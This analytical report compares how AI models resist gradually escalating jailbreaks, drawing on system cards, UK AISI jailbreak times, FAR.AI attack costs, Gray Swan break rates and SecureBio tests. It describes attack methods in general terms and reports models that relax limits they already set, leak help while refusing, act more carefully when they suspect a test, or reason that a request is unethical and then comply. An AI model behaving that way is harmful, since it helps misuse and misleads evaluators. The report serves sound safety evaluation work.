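| Sonnet 4.6 | 92% ± 3 | 85% ± 4 | – | – |
| Mythos Preview | 85% ± 5 | – | – | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 89% ± 3 | 96% ± 2 | 90% ± 4 | 93% ± 3 |
| Mythos 5 | 89% ± 5 | – | 93% ± 5 | – |
| Fable 5 | 88% ± 5 | 98% ± 2 | 88% ± 6 | 93% ± 5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 88% ± 3 | 96% ± 2 | 91% ± 4 | 87% ± 4 |
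| Opus 5 | 86% ± 4 | 99% ± 2 | 91% ± 4 | 91% ± 5 |
| Fable 5.1 / Mythos 5.1 | 84% ± 6 | 100% | 90% ± 5 | 88% ± 6 |

Without the system prompt, no model was clearly better than its predecessor on child safety. The rate fell from 92% to 88% between Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, from 89% to 86% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and from 85% to 84% between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1. Each drop is within its margin of error. The average drop is 2.7 points, with a margin of about 3.4, so the results are consistent with no change or a small decline but hard to reconcile with a substantial improvement.

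With the system prompt, newer models tend to score higher. Sonnet 5 scored 11 points higher than Sonnet 4.6, well beyond the margin of error, and the two later models scored close to 100%. Anthropic had added instructions to the prompt to address weaknesses on child safety. For Fable 5.1, which always reasons, the prompt raised the rate from 84% to 100%. Anthropic gives no margin of error for that 100%, but the margins on its other results imply a test of about 150 conversations. With a test of that size, the true rate could be as low as about 97.5%.

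The improvement on child safety therefore seems to come from the instructions, or from newer models following them better, and not from better judgement in the model without instructions. Software developers who use the API do not get those instructions, but Anthropic encourages them to write their own.

A system prompt doesn't always help. Sonnet 4.6 did worse with one (85%) than without (92%). On elections, the prompt had no consistent effect, as the rate rose for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, stayed the same for Opus 5, and fell slightly for Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1. These figures do not fit Anthropic's general statements that the prompt improved multi-turn results "across domains".

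The election test has twelve scenarios, such as targeting voters by psychological profile or packaging fabricated claims as viral posts. In each, the simulated user escalates step by step. Anthropic runs each scenario ten times with different personas and conversation lengths, for 120 conversations in total. The published margins of error match the standard formula for 120 independent conversations, or 240 where Anthropic tested a model both with and without reasoning.

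But ten runs of one scenario are unlikely to be independent. For Mythos 5.1, the margin would grow from about 5 points to about 9 if the correlation between runs of a scenario were 0.2, and to about 17 if all ten runs always ended the same way. These wider margins apply to estimates of how the model would do on election scenarios in general. The correlation matters less when comparing two models on the same twelve scenarios.

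The cards also give some indication of how much the rates vary by chance. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, and these tests leave the safeguards off. Yet without a system prompt, the model scored 88% on elections under one name and 93% under the other. A five-point difference between two models on this test is therefore weak evidence that they differ.

Single-turn tests would have missed nearly all of these failures. Without the system prompt, Opus 5 responded safely to every harmful single-turn request about child safety and to all 300 about elections, but it behaved inappropriately in 14% of the multi-turn conversations about child safety and 9% of those about elections. The gaps don't measure the effect of conversation alone, because the requests and the grading also differ, but they show that the single-turn tests on these subjects are now too easy to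 distinguish one recent model from the next.

The table also goes back only to Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026, so these results cannot show how Anthropic's models have changed since Claude 2 or Claude 3.

### Surveillance, biological weapons and other areas

Anthropic shows the rates for its other multi-turn tests in charts and summarizes the changes in words. The table covers results without a system prompt, except for the last row, which gives the summary of multi-turn testing as a whole from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

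| New model | Compared with | Overall | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 (June 2026) | Sonnet 4.6 | Broadly level | Some areas | – |
| Opus 5 (July) | Opus 4.8 | Broadly level | – | – |
| Mythos 5.1 (1 September) | Mythos 5 | Broadly level | – | Surveillance, biological weapons, violent extremism |
| Opus 5.5 (22 September) | Opus 5 | Mixed | Biological weapons | Surveillance, influence operations |

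Both September models did worse than their predecessors on surveillance, which includes requests to track or profile people. This is the clearest sign of a decline in the series. On biological weapons, one model did better than its predecessor and the other did worse. Because the predecessors were different, this does not show that Opus 5.5 was better than Mythos 5.1.

These results are for the model without its filters. Anthropic deployed both models with additional biological safeguards, and reports that such safeguards reduced the declines it found in Mythos 5.1, so users of the deployed models would be less likely to get the same replies.

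The series continued in November 2026 with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that these are again one underlying model with different safeguards. Results for the two without safeguards should therefore count as one measurement.

### Where the test suites changed

Several changes in Anthropic's tests make it unsafe to join the rates from successive cards into a single line.

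| System card | Change | Comparison it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | New tests about illegal drugs; tests on grooming and on sexualization of children merged into one | Overall single-turn rates and the separate child-safety rates in earlier cards |
| Sonnet 5 | Substantial revision of the surveillance conversations | Surveillance rates before and after June 2026 |
| Opus 5 | New election conversations | None, but the published multi-turn series begins here |
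| Mythos 5.1 | New influence-operations conversations with stricter grading | Influence-operations rates before and after September 2026 |

The first row comes from *Section 8*, an online summary of the appendix to the Mythos Preview card. The addition of illegal drugs matters because that subject later accounted for much of the decline in Anthropic's single-turn results.

The new influence-operations test has sixteen scenarios with ten conversations each. The simulated user gradually reveals a deceptive aim, often through ordinary-looking tasks such as debugging code, editing text or sorting posts. Anthropic also changed the grading so that partial help towards a harmful outcome counts as harmful, even if the model stops before completing the request.

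A model could behave as before and score lower under this rule. If the assistant in the homework example provides an outline and two paragraphs of the essay before refusing to continue, a grader who looks only for a complete essay would pass the conversation, but one who counts partial help would fail it. The stricter rule measures gradual escalation better, since an attacker can collect useful pieces before the refusal, but it means the earlier rates can't serve as a baseline.

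Anthropic reduces the problem by publishing updated scores for older models in each new card, so models in the same card can usually be compared. In June, however, the revised surveillance test did not include Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had withdrawn in response to a US government export-control directive.

Scores also change for less visible reasons, which Anthropic calls "routine evaluation updates". With the claude.ai system prompt, Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 98.51% of single harmful requests in the July card and 99.54% in the September card. The new Fable 5.1 scored 99.53% in September, level with Fable 5. Comparing that score with Fable 5's July score would wrongly suggest that the newer model had eliminated more than two-thirds of the failures.

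Mythos Preview's single-turn rate moved the other way, from 97.84% in *Section 8* to 95.86% in the Sonnet 5 card. Both shifts are larger than most differences between one model and the next, and far larger than the published margins of error, which cover only chance variation within a fixed test.

The unprompted child-safety rates in conversation appear more stable. For Opus 4.8, Mythos 5, Fable 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, each model's rate is the same in every one of these cards that includes it.

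### How the models failed

Anthropic's policy experts also read the conversations and describe how each model's behaviour differed from its predecessor's. Their observations show whether a model failed to detect where a conversation was heading or detected it and helped anyway, but the experts do not count how often each pattern occurred.

Sonnet 5 raised concerns earlier than Sonnet 4.6. In cybersecurity conversations, it tended to ask what a requested tool was for before starting work, whereas Sonnet 4.6 more often helped step by step until a request was clearly harmful. In one surveillance test, Sonnet 5 built a set of categories for profiling people but refused when next asked to apply them to social media posts.

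Resisting gradual escalation requires asking about the purpose early. Sonnet 5 asked earlier than Sonnet 4.6, but its multi-turn rates without a system prompt were about the same, so the earlier questions did not lead to a clear overall gain. Sonnet 5 also refused 0.59% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, compared with 0.40% for Sonnet 4.6, and most of the increase came from questions about explosives. Some of its earlier objections may therefore reflect greater general caution rather than a better understanding of the conversation.

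When a user asked Opus 5 to research the tactics of people who groom children, it assumed a protective purpose and gave detailed findings. It refused in later turns, once the user's bad intent became more apparent, but the user already had the information. Anthropic notes that this material is generally available, so the harm in this case may have been small. A refusal this late would be more serious if the information were hard to find.

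Opus 5's longer answers sometimes created a similar problem. It explained its refusals more fully than Opus 4.8, which Anthropic considers an improvement, but in one conversation about fake social media accounts, the explanation was detailed enough to help the user anticipate how platforms detect such accounts. Opus 5 was also more willing to produce questionable content when a user presented it as a mock-up, fiction or role-play.

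Opus 5 did better in some election conversations. When a user asked for reactions to a debate in the voices of several fictional people, Opus 5 declined because the posts could serve as templates for a fake grassroots campaign. Anthropic's reviewers found fewer failed and borderline replies from Opus 5 than from Opus 4.8, although the published rates for the two models are almost the same.

The September card identifies a weakness in how Mythos 5.1 "carries a safety judgment through an extended conversation". Sometimes the model helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes it relaxed a limit that it had already set. In the second case, the model had already recognized the risk, which suggests that training a model to notice harmful intent isn't enough if users can later talk it out of its conclusion.

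Mythos 5.1 was also somewhat more likely than Mythos 5 to comply with a request when the user gave an academic or historical reason for it. For example, it was slightly more likely to speak in the voice of an extremist. Anthropic says these patterns "were not pervasive" and that the claude.ai system prompt partly corrected them.

The model usually refused to help with the most harmful steps. In an influence-operations test, it helped with ordinary campaign messages but refused to produce the coordinated posting schedule and false account histories that would have disguised the accounts as independent people. In an election test, it kept refusing to create a list of supporters with invented identities as the user reframed the request several times, but while refusing, it described in prose how someone could construct such a list.

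A conversation like this is difficult to score because a judge that looks for refusals would count it as a success for the model, while one that looks for useful information might count it as a failure. Anthropic addresses this problem for one area of harm by treating partial help as harmful in the new influence-operations test.

### Automated attacks on the cyber safeguards

The cards also report a tougher automated test that covers only cyberattacks and includes the filters around the model. The attacker is a helpful-only model playing a human red teamer. It can send up to 400 messages to the target and learns when the safeguards have blocked it. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else, much as Crescendo's automated tool did.

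Each task has a concrete goal inside an isolated computer system, and a program checks whether the attacker achieved it. This avoids the unreliable judging that affects most conversation tests. However, the result depends on both the filters and the model, so it cannot show whether the model itself resists escalation.

Anthropic describes the success rate against Opus 5 as "very low" and similar to Fable 5's. For Fable 5.1, it removed two tasks from the test, added seven, strengthened the isolation of the test systems and standardized on eight runs per model. It then reran the test on Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so the results for those four models remain comparable. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. Hired outside testers attack the same safeguards before release.

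The steady results on this cyber test are compatible with the declines on surveillance and violent extremism. Anthropic has built dedicated filters for cyber misuse, while the conversation tests are run with such filters off. A product can therefore remain protected even when its underlying model has become slightly easier to lead into harmful responses.

### The meaning of "safer than its predecessor"

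*Building strong safety evaluations*, an essay Anthropic published in November 2026, says that when Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals [evaluations] someone built". The essay adds that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it.

It also distinguishes safety tests from tests of ability. A safety test measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, including how likely and severe the harm would be. These are separate quantities, so a new model can improve on one and get worse on another.

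Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model achieved the best scores to date on the automated behavioral audit, which tests Claude in thousands of simulated scenarios. Improvements included fewer actions that are hard to reverse or that exceed the limits a user has set. But the model's system card reports that it did worse than Opus 5 in conversations about surveillance and influence operations. When working as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools, it also refused malicious requests less often than the other models Anthropic compared.

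Opus 5.5 is safer than Opus 5 on the audit but less safe on some tests of deliberate misuse. The conversation tests are more relevant to gradual escalation, because an agent that respects its user's limits could still help a user with harmful aims.

Configuration also affects the single-turn results. The table gives the share of single harmful requests that each model answered harmlessly. The Mythos rows show results without the system prompt, and the Fable rows show results for the same models with it.

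| Earlier and later model | Configuration | Earlier | Later | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and 5 | No system prompt | 97.71% | 96.65% | −1.06 |
| Sonnet 4.6 and 5 | System prompt | 98.29% | 99.20% | +0.91 |
| Opus 4.8 and 5 | No system prompt | 97.46% | 96.34% | −1.12 |
| Opus 4.8 and 5 | System prompt | 98.79% | 98.54% | −0.25 |
| Mythos 5 and 5.1 | No system prompt | 97.09% | 94.67% | −2.42 |
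| Fable 5 and 5.1 | System prompt | 99.54% | 99.53% | −0.01 |

Without the system prompt, the newer model in all three pairs did worse than the older one, by more than the margins of error. The Opus 5.5 card reports a further slight fall from Opus 5. With the prompt, the newer model did better in one pair, slightly worse in another and the same in the third.

Much of the decline without the prompt came from advice on illegal drugs. The models often refused the explicit request but then gave practical details intended to make drug use less dangerous. Anthropic grades this test conservatively and notes that many of the failed replies from Mythos 5.1 discouraged drug use. The figures do not mean that the models became much more willing to help with weapons or violence, although targeted violence also contributed to the decline for Mythos 5.1, to a lesser extent.

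In two of the three pairs, the newer model also refused harmless requests less often. Opus 5 refused 0.09% of them, compared with 0.35% for Opus 4.8, and Mythos 5.1 refused none, compared with 0.03% for Mythos 5. Making a model more helpful on sensitive subjects may also lead to more replies with unwanted detail. Sonnet 5 is an exception, because it did worse on both harmful and harmless requests.

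A gain or loss on single-request tests does not predict a similar change on multi-turn tests, or vice versa. In Cisco's test, GPT-5.4 resisted single prompts better than GPT-5.2 but was no better in conversation. In Anthropic's system cards, resistance to single requests fell while most multi-turn results stayed about level.

Some outside reviewers think Anthropic's system cards are too positive. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research organization Simula, describes a report which argues that the card understates how serious the model's safety regressions are. The report also finds comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and treats them as a pattern across frontier developers. Its criticism is about safety in general, not gradual escalation specifically.

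Anthropic publishes results that reflect badly on its new models, including the declines on surveillance, so it is less likely to be hiding all unfavourable results. But it chooses the scenarios, writes the rubrics and supplies the model that plays the user. It can also understate a decline by describing results as "broadly comparable" when the test is too small to detect a real drop of several points.

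### OpenAI's refusal rates

OpenAI's published figures provide less information about conversations. Its *Safety evaluations hub* groups the tests used in its system cards into four kinds: disallowed content, jailbreaks, factual errors, and how a model prioritizes instructions from different sources. None is specifically for attacks that build up over a conversation.

In an account of its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell by almost four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%.

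OpenAI attributes this to new training techniques, so it is evidence that model-level safeguards have improved, at least on one subject. The improvements OpenAI describes for GPT-5.6 were mainly at the system level. They included classifiers that detect abuse from the model's internal activity, and better coverage of universal jailbreaks that automated red-teaming had found.

A per-request refusal rate does not measure how often an attacker would succeed over a whole conversation. If an attacker had five independent tries, and every request the model did not refuse counted as a success, the chance of at least one success would be about 93% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 36% for GPT-6 Astra. Simply repeating a request would probably succeed less often, and an attacker who adapts to each reply could succeed more often. In either case, the improvement from Sol to Astra would be considerable, but much smaller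 than the per-request figures suggest.

Refusals are also an imperfect measure of harm. A model can answer with only safe information, as OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do, or it can refuse but reveal something useful in its explanation, as Mythos 5.1 did in the election test. The change in refusal rate from 59% to 91.5% is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't measure how much help an attacker gets.

OpenAI also reports that it improved its safeguards' ability to use context from multiple conversations. This could help against attackers who rephrase a refused request in a new chat or split a harmful task across several chats so that no single one reveals their aim.

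OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a caution similar to the one in Anthropic's essay. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised the alignment section to explain that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It also told readers to consider evidence that models can recognize when they are being tested. If a model behaves more carefully when it suspects a test, a simulated user who escalates unnaturally could make it look more resistant than it would be with a real user.

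## Complete products: the time and money needed to break safeguards

Most system-card results describe a model with its filters off, but the public uses a complete product in which the model is only one layer. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists the other layers as checks that run while the model writes, signals from the user's account, access levels that vary by user, monitoring and enforcement. A new product can therefore be harder to misuse even if the model inside it is no better at resisting gradual escalation.

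Testers of complete products often report how long an attack took or how much it cost, because skilled attackers usually succeed eventually. If they break both an old product and a new one, the success rate is 100% for each, even if the new one took forty times as long.

### How the extra layers help in a long conversation

A filter that checks only the reply does not process the earlier messages that make a harmful request look like a natural next step. In the homework example, a filter that detects finished essays could block the last few paragraphs no matter how innocently the conversation began.

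OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports that persistent expert red teamers got past the model's own refusals in tests of its biological safeguards, but a separate classifier flagged the serious cases. The final launch configuration blocked every high-severity jailbreak that these testers had found and verified. A test of the model alone would have counted those attacks as successes, even though the complete product blocked them.

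Some layers also cover more than the current conversation. According to the same card, OpenAI may act against an account that shows "a pattern of escalation toward harmful outcomes". This could catch a user who spreads small steps over several chats that each look harmless to the model. But reviewing an account takes time, so this layer probably does more to limit repeated misuse than to prevent the first successful attempt.

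Filters are most useful when an attacker needs many harmful replies. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 explains that the company worries less about one reply slipping past one layer, because someone trying to build a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help with many steps. If a filter misses each harmful message with probability q, and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses all k messages is

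q^k.

OpenAI reports that its safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts from red teamers working on a set of tasks about novel biological threats, so q, the chance that a message gets through, is 6.5%. At this rate, three messages in a row would get through only about 0.03% of the time. This formula favours the defender because every message must succeed, unlike the formula for repeated tries, where the attacker needs only one success.

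In practice, the misses are not independent, because a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards fail repeatedly. That removes most of this advantage, so testers of complete products focus on how hard such a jailbreak is to find.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has tested frontier models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first system, using a publicly known attack. The second system took them more than 7 hours because they had to develop a new attack.

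They succeeded in both cases, as they had with every other system they had tested. The information they obtained was almost as accurate as what a similarly capable model would give with no safeguards.

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". But UK AISI does not name the two systems or say whether the same developer made both, so the comparison may not be between a model and its successor.

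Xander Davies, who works on the institute's tests, gave two more comparisons in a talk that month, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025).

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | about 42 |
| One model, other harms and biological misuse | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours | about 30 |
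| Recent models from two developers | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours | about 10 |

The difference between subjects on one model is nearly as large as the improvement over six months. Experts may need hours to break a product's safeguards on biology but only minutes on another subject. Some of the 40-fold increase could also reflect the gap between developers rather than progress over time. UK AISI found little correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, and credits the gains mainly to the companies' targeted investment in safeguards.

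Ten minutes is also a very low starting point. Without the public attack to use on the older system, the experts might have needed an hour or two to develop their own, and the ratio would have been much smaller. But Davies expects attacks to become more sophisticated as defences improve. If the experts were more skilled by the time they tested the newer system, the ratio understates the improvement.

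Search times vary by luck too. If two systems are equally hard to break and a jailbreak is equally likely to turn up in any minute of searching, the chance that the second system takes at least r times as long as the first is 1/(1 + r). For the 42-fold increase, that chance is about 2.3%, so luck alone is unlikely to explain it. For the tenfold gap between developers, the chance is about 9%.

UK AISI had not published a second trends report by late November 2026, but results for individual models had appeared since the first. In April 2026, UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. According to OpenAI, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query the company had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking whether the final version was stronger.

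Six hours is far longer than the 10 minutes that Davies gave for harms other than biological misuse. This would be consistent with the strongest safeguards having been extended from biology to cybersecurity, but the two figures come from different models and possibly different kinds of request.

According to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card, UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. Penligent adds that OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks, but that the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. The newer results therefore show no further increase in the time needed to break safeguards like the earlier one from minutes to hours.

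Expert hours may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once a computer does most of the searching, breaking safeguards depends more on computing power and access to the model than on an expert's time.

None of these times measures gradual escalation alone. The experts could use other methods, and the published results do not break the times down by method. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked in multi-turn settings where the model acted as an agent. This shows that the jailbreak kept working through a long task, but not that the attackers built up to it in small steps.

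### The cost of finding a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organization, measures resistance to jailbreaks in dollars. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), it broke known jailbreaks into components and built a toolkit that automatically recombines them. It then ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under the same conditions.

FAR.AI counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The cost is an estimate of what an attacker with the toolkit would have to spend to find one such attack.

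| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for an attack that worked in every domain, $24 for cyber alone |

FAR.AI gives its full calculation in a technical report. In a simplified version, if testing one candidate attack costs c dollars and a share u of candidates are universal, finding a universal one costs c/u dollars on average. For example, if each test costs $1 and one candidate in 50 is universal, an attacker would spend an average of $50.

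When a tester finds no universal jailbreak, u is unknown and the result is only a lower limit. In the simple version, a tester who spends a given amount without success can be 95% confident that the average cost is more than a third of that amount. To be equally confident that the average is above $14,000, the tester would have to spend about $42,000 without success. The true cost for the two strongest models could be just above $14,000 or many times higher.

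The time and money needed could also be lower for an attacker who works differently. FAR.AI's headline figures are for an attacker who puts in little effort, and FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold on some models. It also withheld some attacks.

UK AISI's experts found some universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours, while FAR.AI found none for GPT-5.6 Sol. The experts tested pre-launch versions, and OpenAI mitigated the attacks they reported. But they could also invent new methods, whereas FAR.AI's toolkit recombined known ones. At an assumed $200 an hour, the six hours that UK AISI worked on GPT-5.5 would cost $1,200. The $14,000 figure is therefore best read as the cost of automated searching with known techniques, not the least that a skilled attacker would have to spend.

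Safeguards nevertheless differ greatly between developers. Some attacks that worked on Grok 4.5 used components anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes. An attacker refused by one product can move to another, so strong safeguards at two companies offer limited protection while comparable models remain easy to break.

These costs don't show a trend over time, because the July test covered only one model from each of four developers. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) examined the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that a public jailbreak written for its predecessor still worked without any changes. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain.

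*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives no separate cost for gradual escalation. It attributes its results to combinations of popular jailbreak techniques, so the results provide little evidence of how the four models would respond to an attacker who adapted each message to the conversation.

### One answer or a reusable method

Both UK AISI and FAR.AI measure the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many requests. Gradual escalation often has a narrower aim. A conversation built by hand around one goal may be useless for the next, so it would not count as a universal jailbreak even if it worked in five minutes.

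This helps to explain results that seem to conflict. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, yet Franco's rewriting attacks drew prohibited content from the same model on about 5% of goals, far below the 75% that FAR.AI requires for a universal jailbreak. Similarly, Cisco's July 2026 finding on biological weapons is evidence that gradual escalation still worked on complete products, but a few answers on a dangerous subject are much less than reliable help through a long project.

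The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also tested consumer products. It ran four covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, using two scenarios. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that all four chatbots refused at first, but the testers later got information that the office judged viable for planning attacks. Given the initial refusals, this seems closer to persistence than to gradual escalation. Four tests are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that an attacker may not need a universal jailbreak to get something useful.

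An increase in the time and money needed to find universal jailbreaks still matters, because the most serious misuse probably requires sustained help. But they could increase a hundredfold while a single escalating conversation remained nearly as effective as before.

### Break rates per attempt

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports a break rate, the chance that one attempt succeeds, which is closer to an ordinary attack success rate. By December 2026, it had tested 54 models on requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, using single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks. The table shows the newest models with both results on the tracker's front page, all from mid-November 2026.

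| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Gemini 4 Neon's rate is about four times GPT-6.2 Astra's on chemical misuse and twice as high on biological misuse. An attacker can try more than once, so the overall chance of success is higher than the three low rates suggest. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten attempts at biological misuse would succeed at least once about 25% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 47% with Gemini 4 Neon. Simply repeating the same attempt would probably succeed less often.

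The three models cannot show whether safeguards have improved, because two come from the same OpenAI release and the third comes from another developer. The tracker covers 54 models, which could be enough to compare each developer's models over time, but its headline rates combine single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Even a steady fall in those rates could come entirely from better resistance to single prompts.

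Gray Swan also runs public competitions, which supply attacks for its tests. In one held from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Only 1,179 participants, about 26%, broke any model. Those who did averaged 133 breaks each, probably because they could reuse a method that worked. The average break rate therefore doesn't describe the typical participant, who never succeeded, or the skilled minority.

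The competition also counts every user message as an attempt, which makes gradual escalation look less effective than it is. If every attacker sent four harmless messages and succeeded with the fifth, the break rate would be 20%, even though the model failed in every conversation.

Gray Swan has a commercial interest in this subject. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company offered $300,000 in prizes for new ways to jailbreak leading companies' models. It also sells safeguards, including Cygnet, the model that Scale AI's red teamers broke in 2024. In December 2026, the tracker added results for a Cygnet version of Nemotron on a different benchmark. Like Cisco, Gray Swan gains if models in general look vulnerable and has less reason to favour one generation over the next. But it also gains if its own product compares well with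 others. It keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

### Trained refusals and filters on the same model

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) separates the model's own refusals from blocks by the filters. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, could do this because OpenAI gave it several versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards. One test measured whether the model, working as an agent, would help evade the checks that companies perform on synthetic DNA orders.

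| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| No biological safeguards in the model or around it | 0% |
| Early version with the filters off | 2.1% |
| Updated version with the filters off | 100% |
| Three versions with full production safeguards | 100% |

Earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused every request with their filters off, but the early version refused almost nothing. It sometimes replaced the dangerous material with something harmless and then helped with the request. SecureBio considers this a risk because a user could apply the same help to the dangerous material. An automated judge might well count such a reply as safe.

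SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. With the filters off, the refusal rate rose from 2.1% to 100%. The production versions refused everything throughout because their filters blocked the requests. Someone who tested only the product would have missed that the model's own refusals had largely disappeared on this task, while testing only the early version without filters would have led to the conclusion that the whole product was unsafe.

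The filters were decisive in this case, but SecureBio argues that the model's own refusals are still necessary. An attacker may find a way past the filters, and OpenAI may turn them off for users with trusted access. The two layers protect best when they fail on different requests.

The speed of the repair is encouraging, but the repair concerns only one task. The DNA test is a known benchmark that measures willingness to help with a harmful task, and refusing every request on it does not show how the model would respond to a conversation that approaches the same subject gradually. SecureBio found in its assessment of an earlier OpenAI model that changing how a prompt was constructed could weaken refusals, but it did not systematically test jailbreaks.

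The main evidence on how well OpenAI's recent models resist jailbreaks over longer interactions comes from the company itself. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories". It credits new safety training, so the claim covers the model as well as the filters. OpenAI bases the claim on offline tests and on internal and external attacks, but its summary gives no success rate for long conversations, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

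### Changes after release

SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows how much a product's behaviour can change when its developer adjusts the filters after release. BioTIER is a set of 542 biology prompts written by experts. Each model gets one score for how many hazardous prompts it refuses and another for how many harmless or borderline prompts it answers.

| Model | Score | Earlier | Later |
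|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hazardous prompts refused | 46% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | Hazardous prompts refused | 88.5% | about 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Harmless or borderline prompts answered | 37.3% | 56.7% |

At first, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only in the text of its replies. Later, almost all its refusals were blocks by the service around the model. SecureBio concludes that Google had probably added a filter or made an existing one stricter. Changes in the number of blocks also explain the results for Grok and Claude, so none of these shifts is evidence that any of the models had become better or worse at recognizing harm.

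Claude Opus 5.5's score rose by 19 points between 29 October and 5 November 2026, while its refusal rate for hazardous prompts stayed near 99%. Anthropic had made the product more useful to people with legitimate questions, with almost no loss of protection against the direct requests in the benchmark. A test of attacks alone would not have shown this improvement. Grok also answered slightly more harmless prompts than before, but it refused fewer hazardous ones.

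These shifts complicate any comparison of complete products over time, although they do not measure resistance to gradual escalation, because BioTIER sends single prompts. A filter that blocks a larger share of hazardous replies would probably also stop some escalating conversations, and a later change could let them through again. To compare two generations fairly, a tester would have to attack both products in the same period and record which layer stopped each attempt. Even then, the older product's result would reflect its protection at the time of the test, which may be better or worse than at release.

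## The same model with reasoning on and off

Two generations of a model can differ in size, training data, safety training and filters, so a fall in the attack success rate has many possible causes. Reasoning is one of the main changes since the GPT-4 era, and some models can either answer directly or write out their reasoning first. Testing one of these models in both settings keeps most of the other factors constant.

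### How reasoning could help or hurt

In a gradually escalating conversation, the latest message often looks harmless by itself. A model that answers directly has to decide whether to comply as it writes its first few words, while a model that reasons can first review the conversation, infer what the user probably wants, and compare that with its rules. In the homework example, the assistant might note that it has already supplied an outline and three paragraphs, infer that one more would complete the graded essay, and recall that it shouldn't write graded essays.

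But the assistant could also reason to the opposite answer. It might note that it has helped with every other paragraph, that pupils learn from examples, and that refusing now would be inconsistent. In *SafeRBench*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) divided the reasoning of 19 models into short segments and labelled each one. On a typical safe path, the model infers what the user wants, flags a legal or ethical problem, and offers safer help. On an unsafe path, it infers what the user wants and goes straight to the harmful content, adding any warning too late to prevent it.

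Sometimes a model recognizes that a request is harmful and helps anyway. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a small reasoning model that was made to consider whether a request was harmful before answering it. Asked for a sexist email about a colleague, the model wrote that this would be unethical and illegal, then continued, "since the user has requested to write a sexist email, I'll proceed". The paper attributes this behavior to training on mathematics and coding, which teaches models to understand a problem and then solve it without first deciding whether they should.

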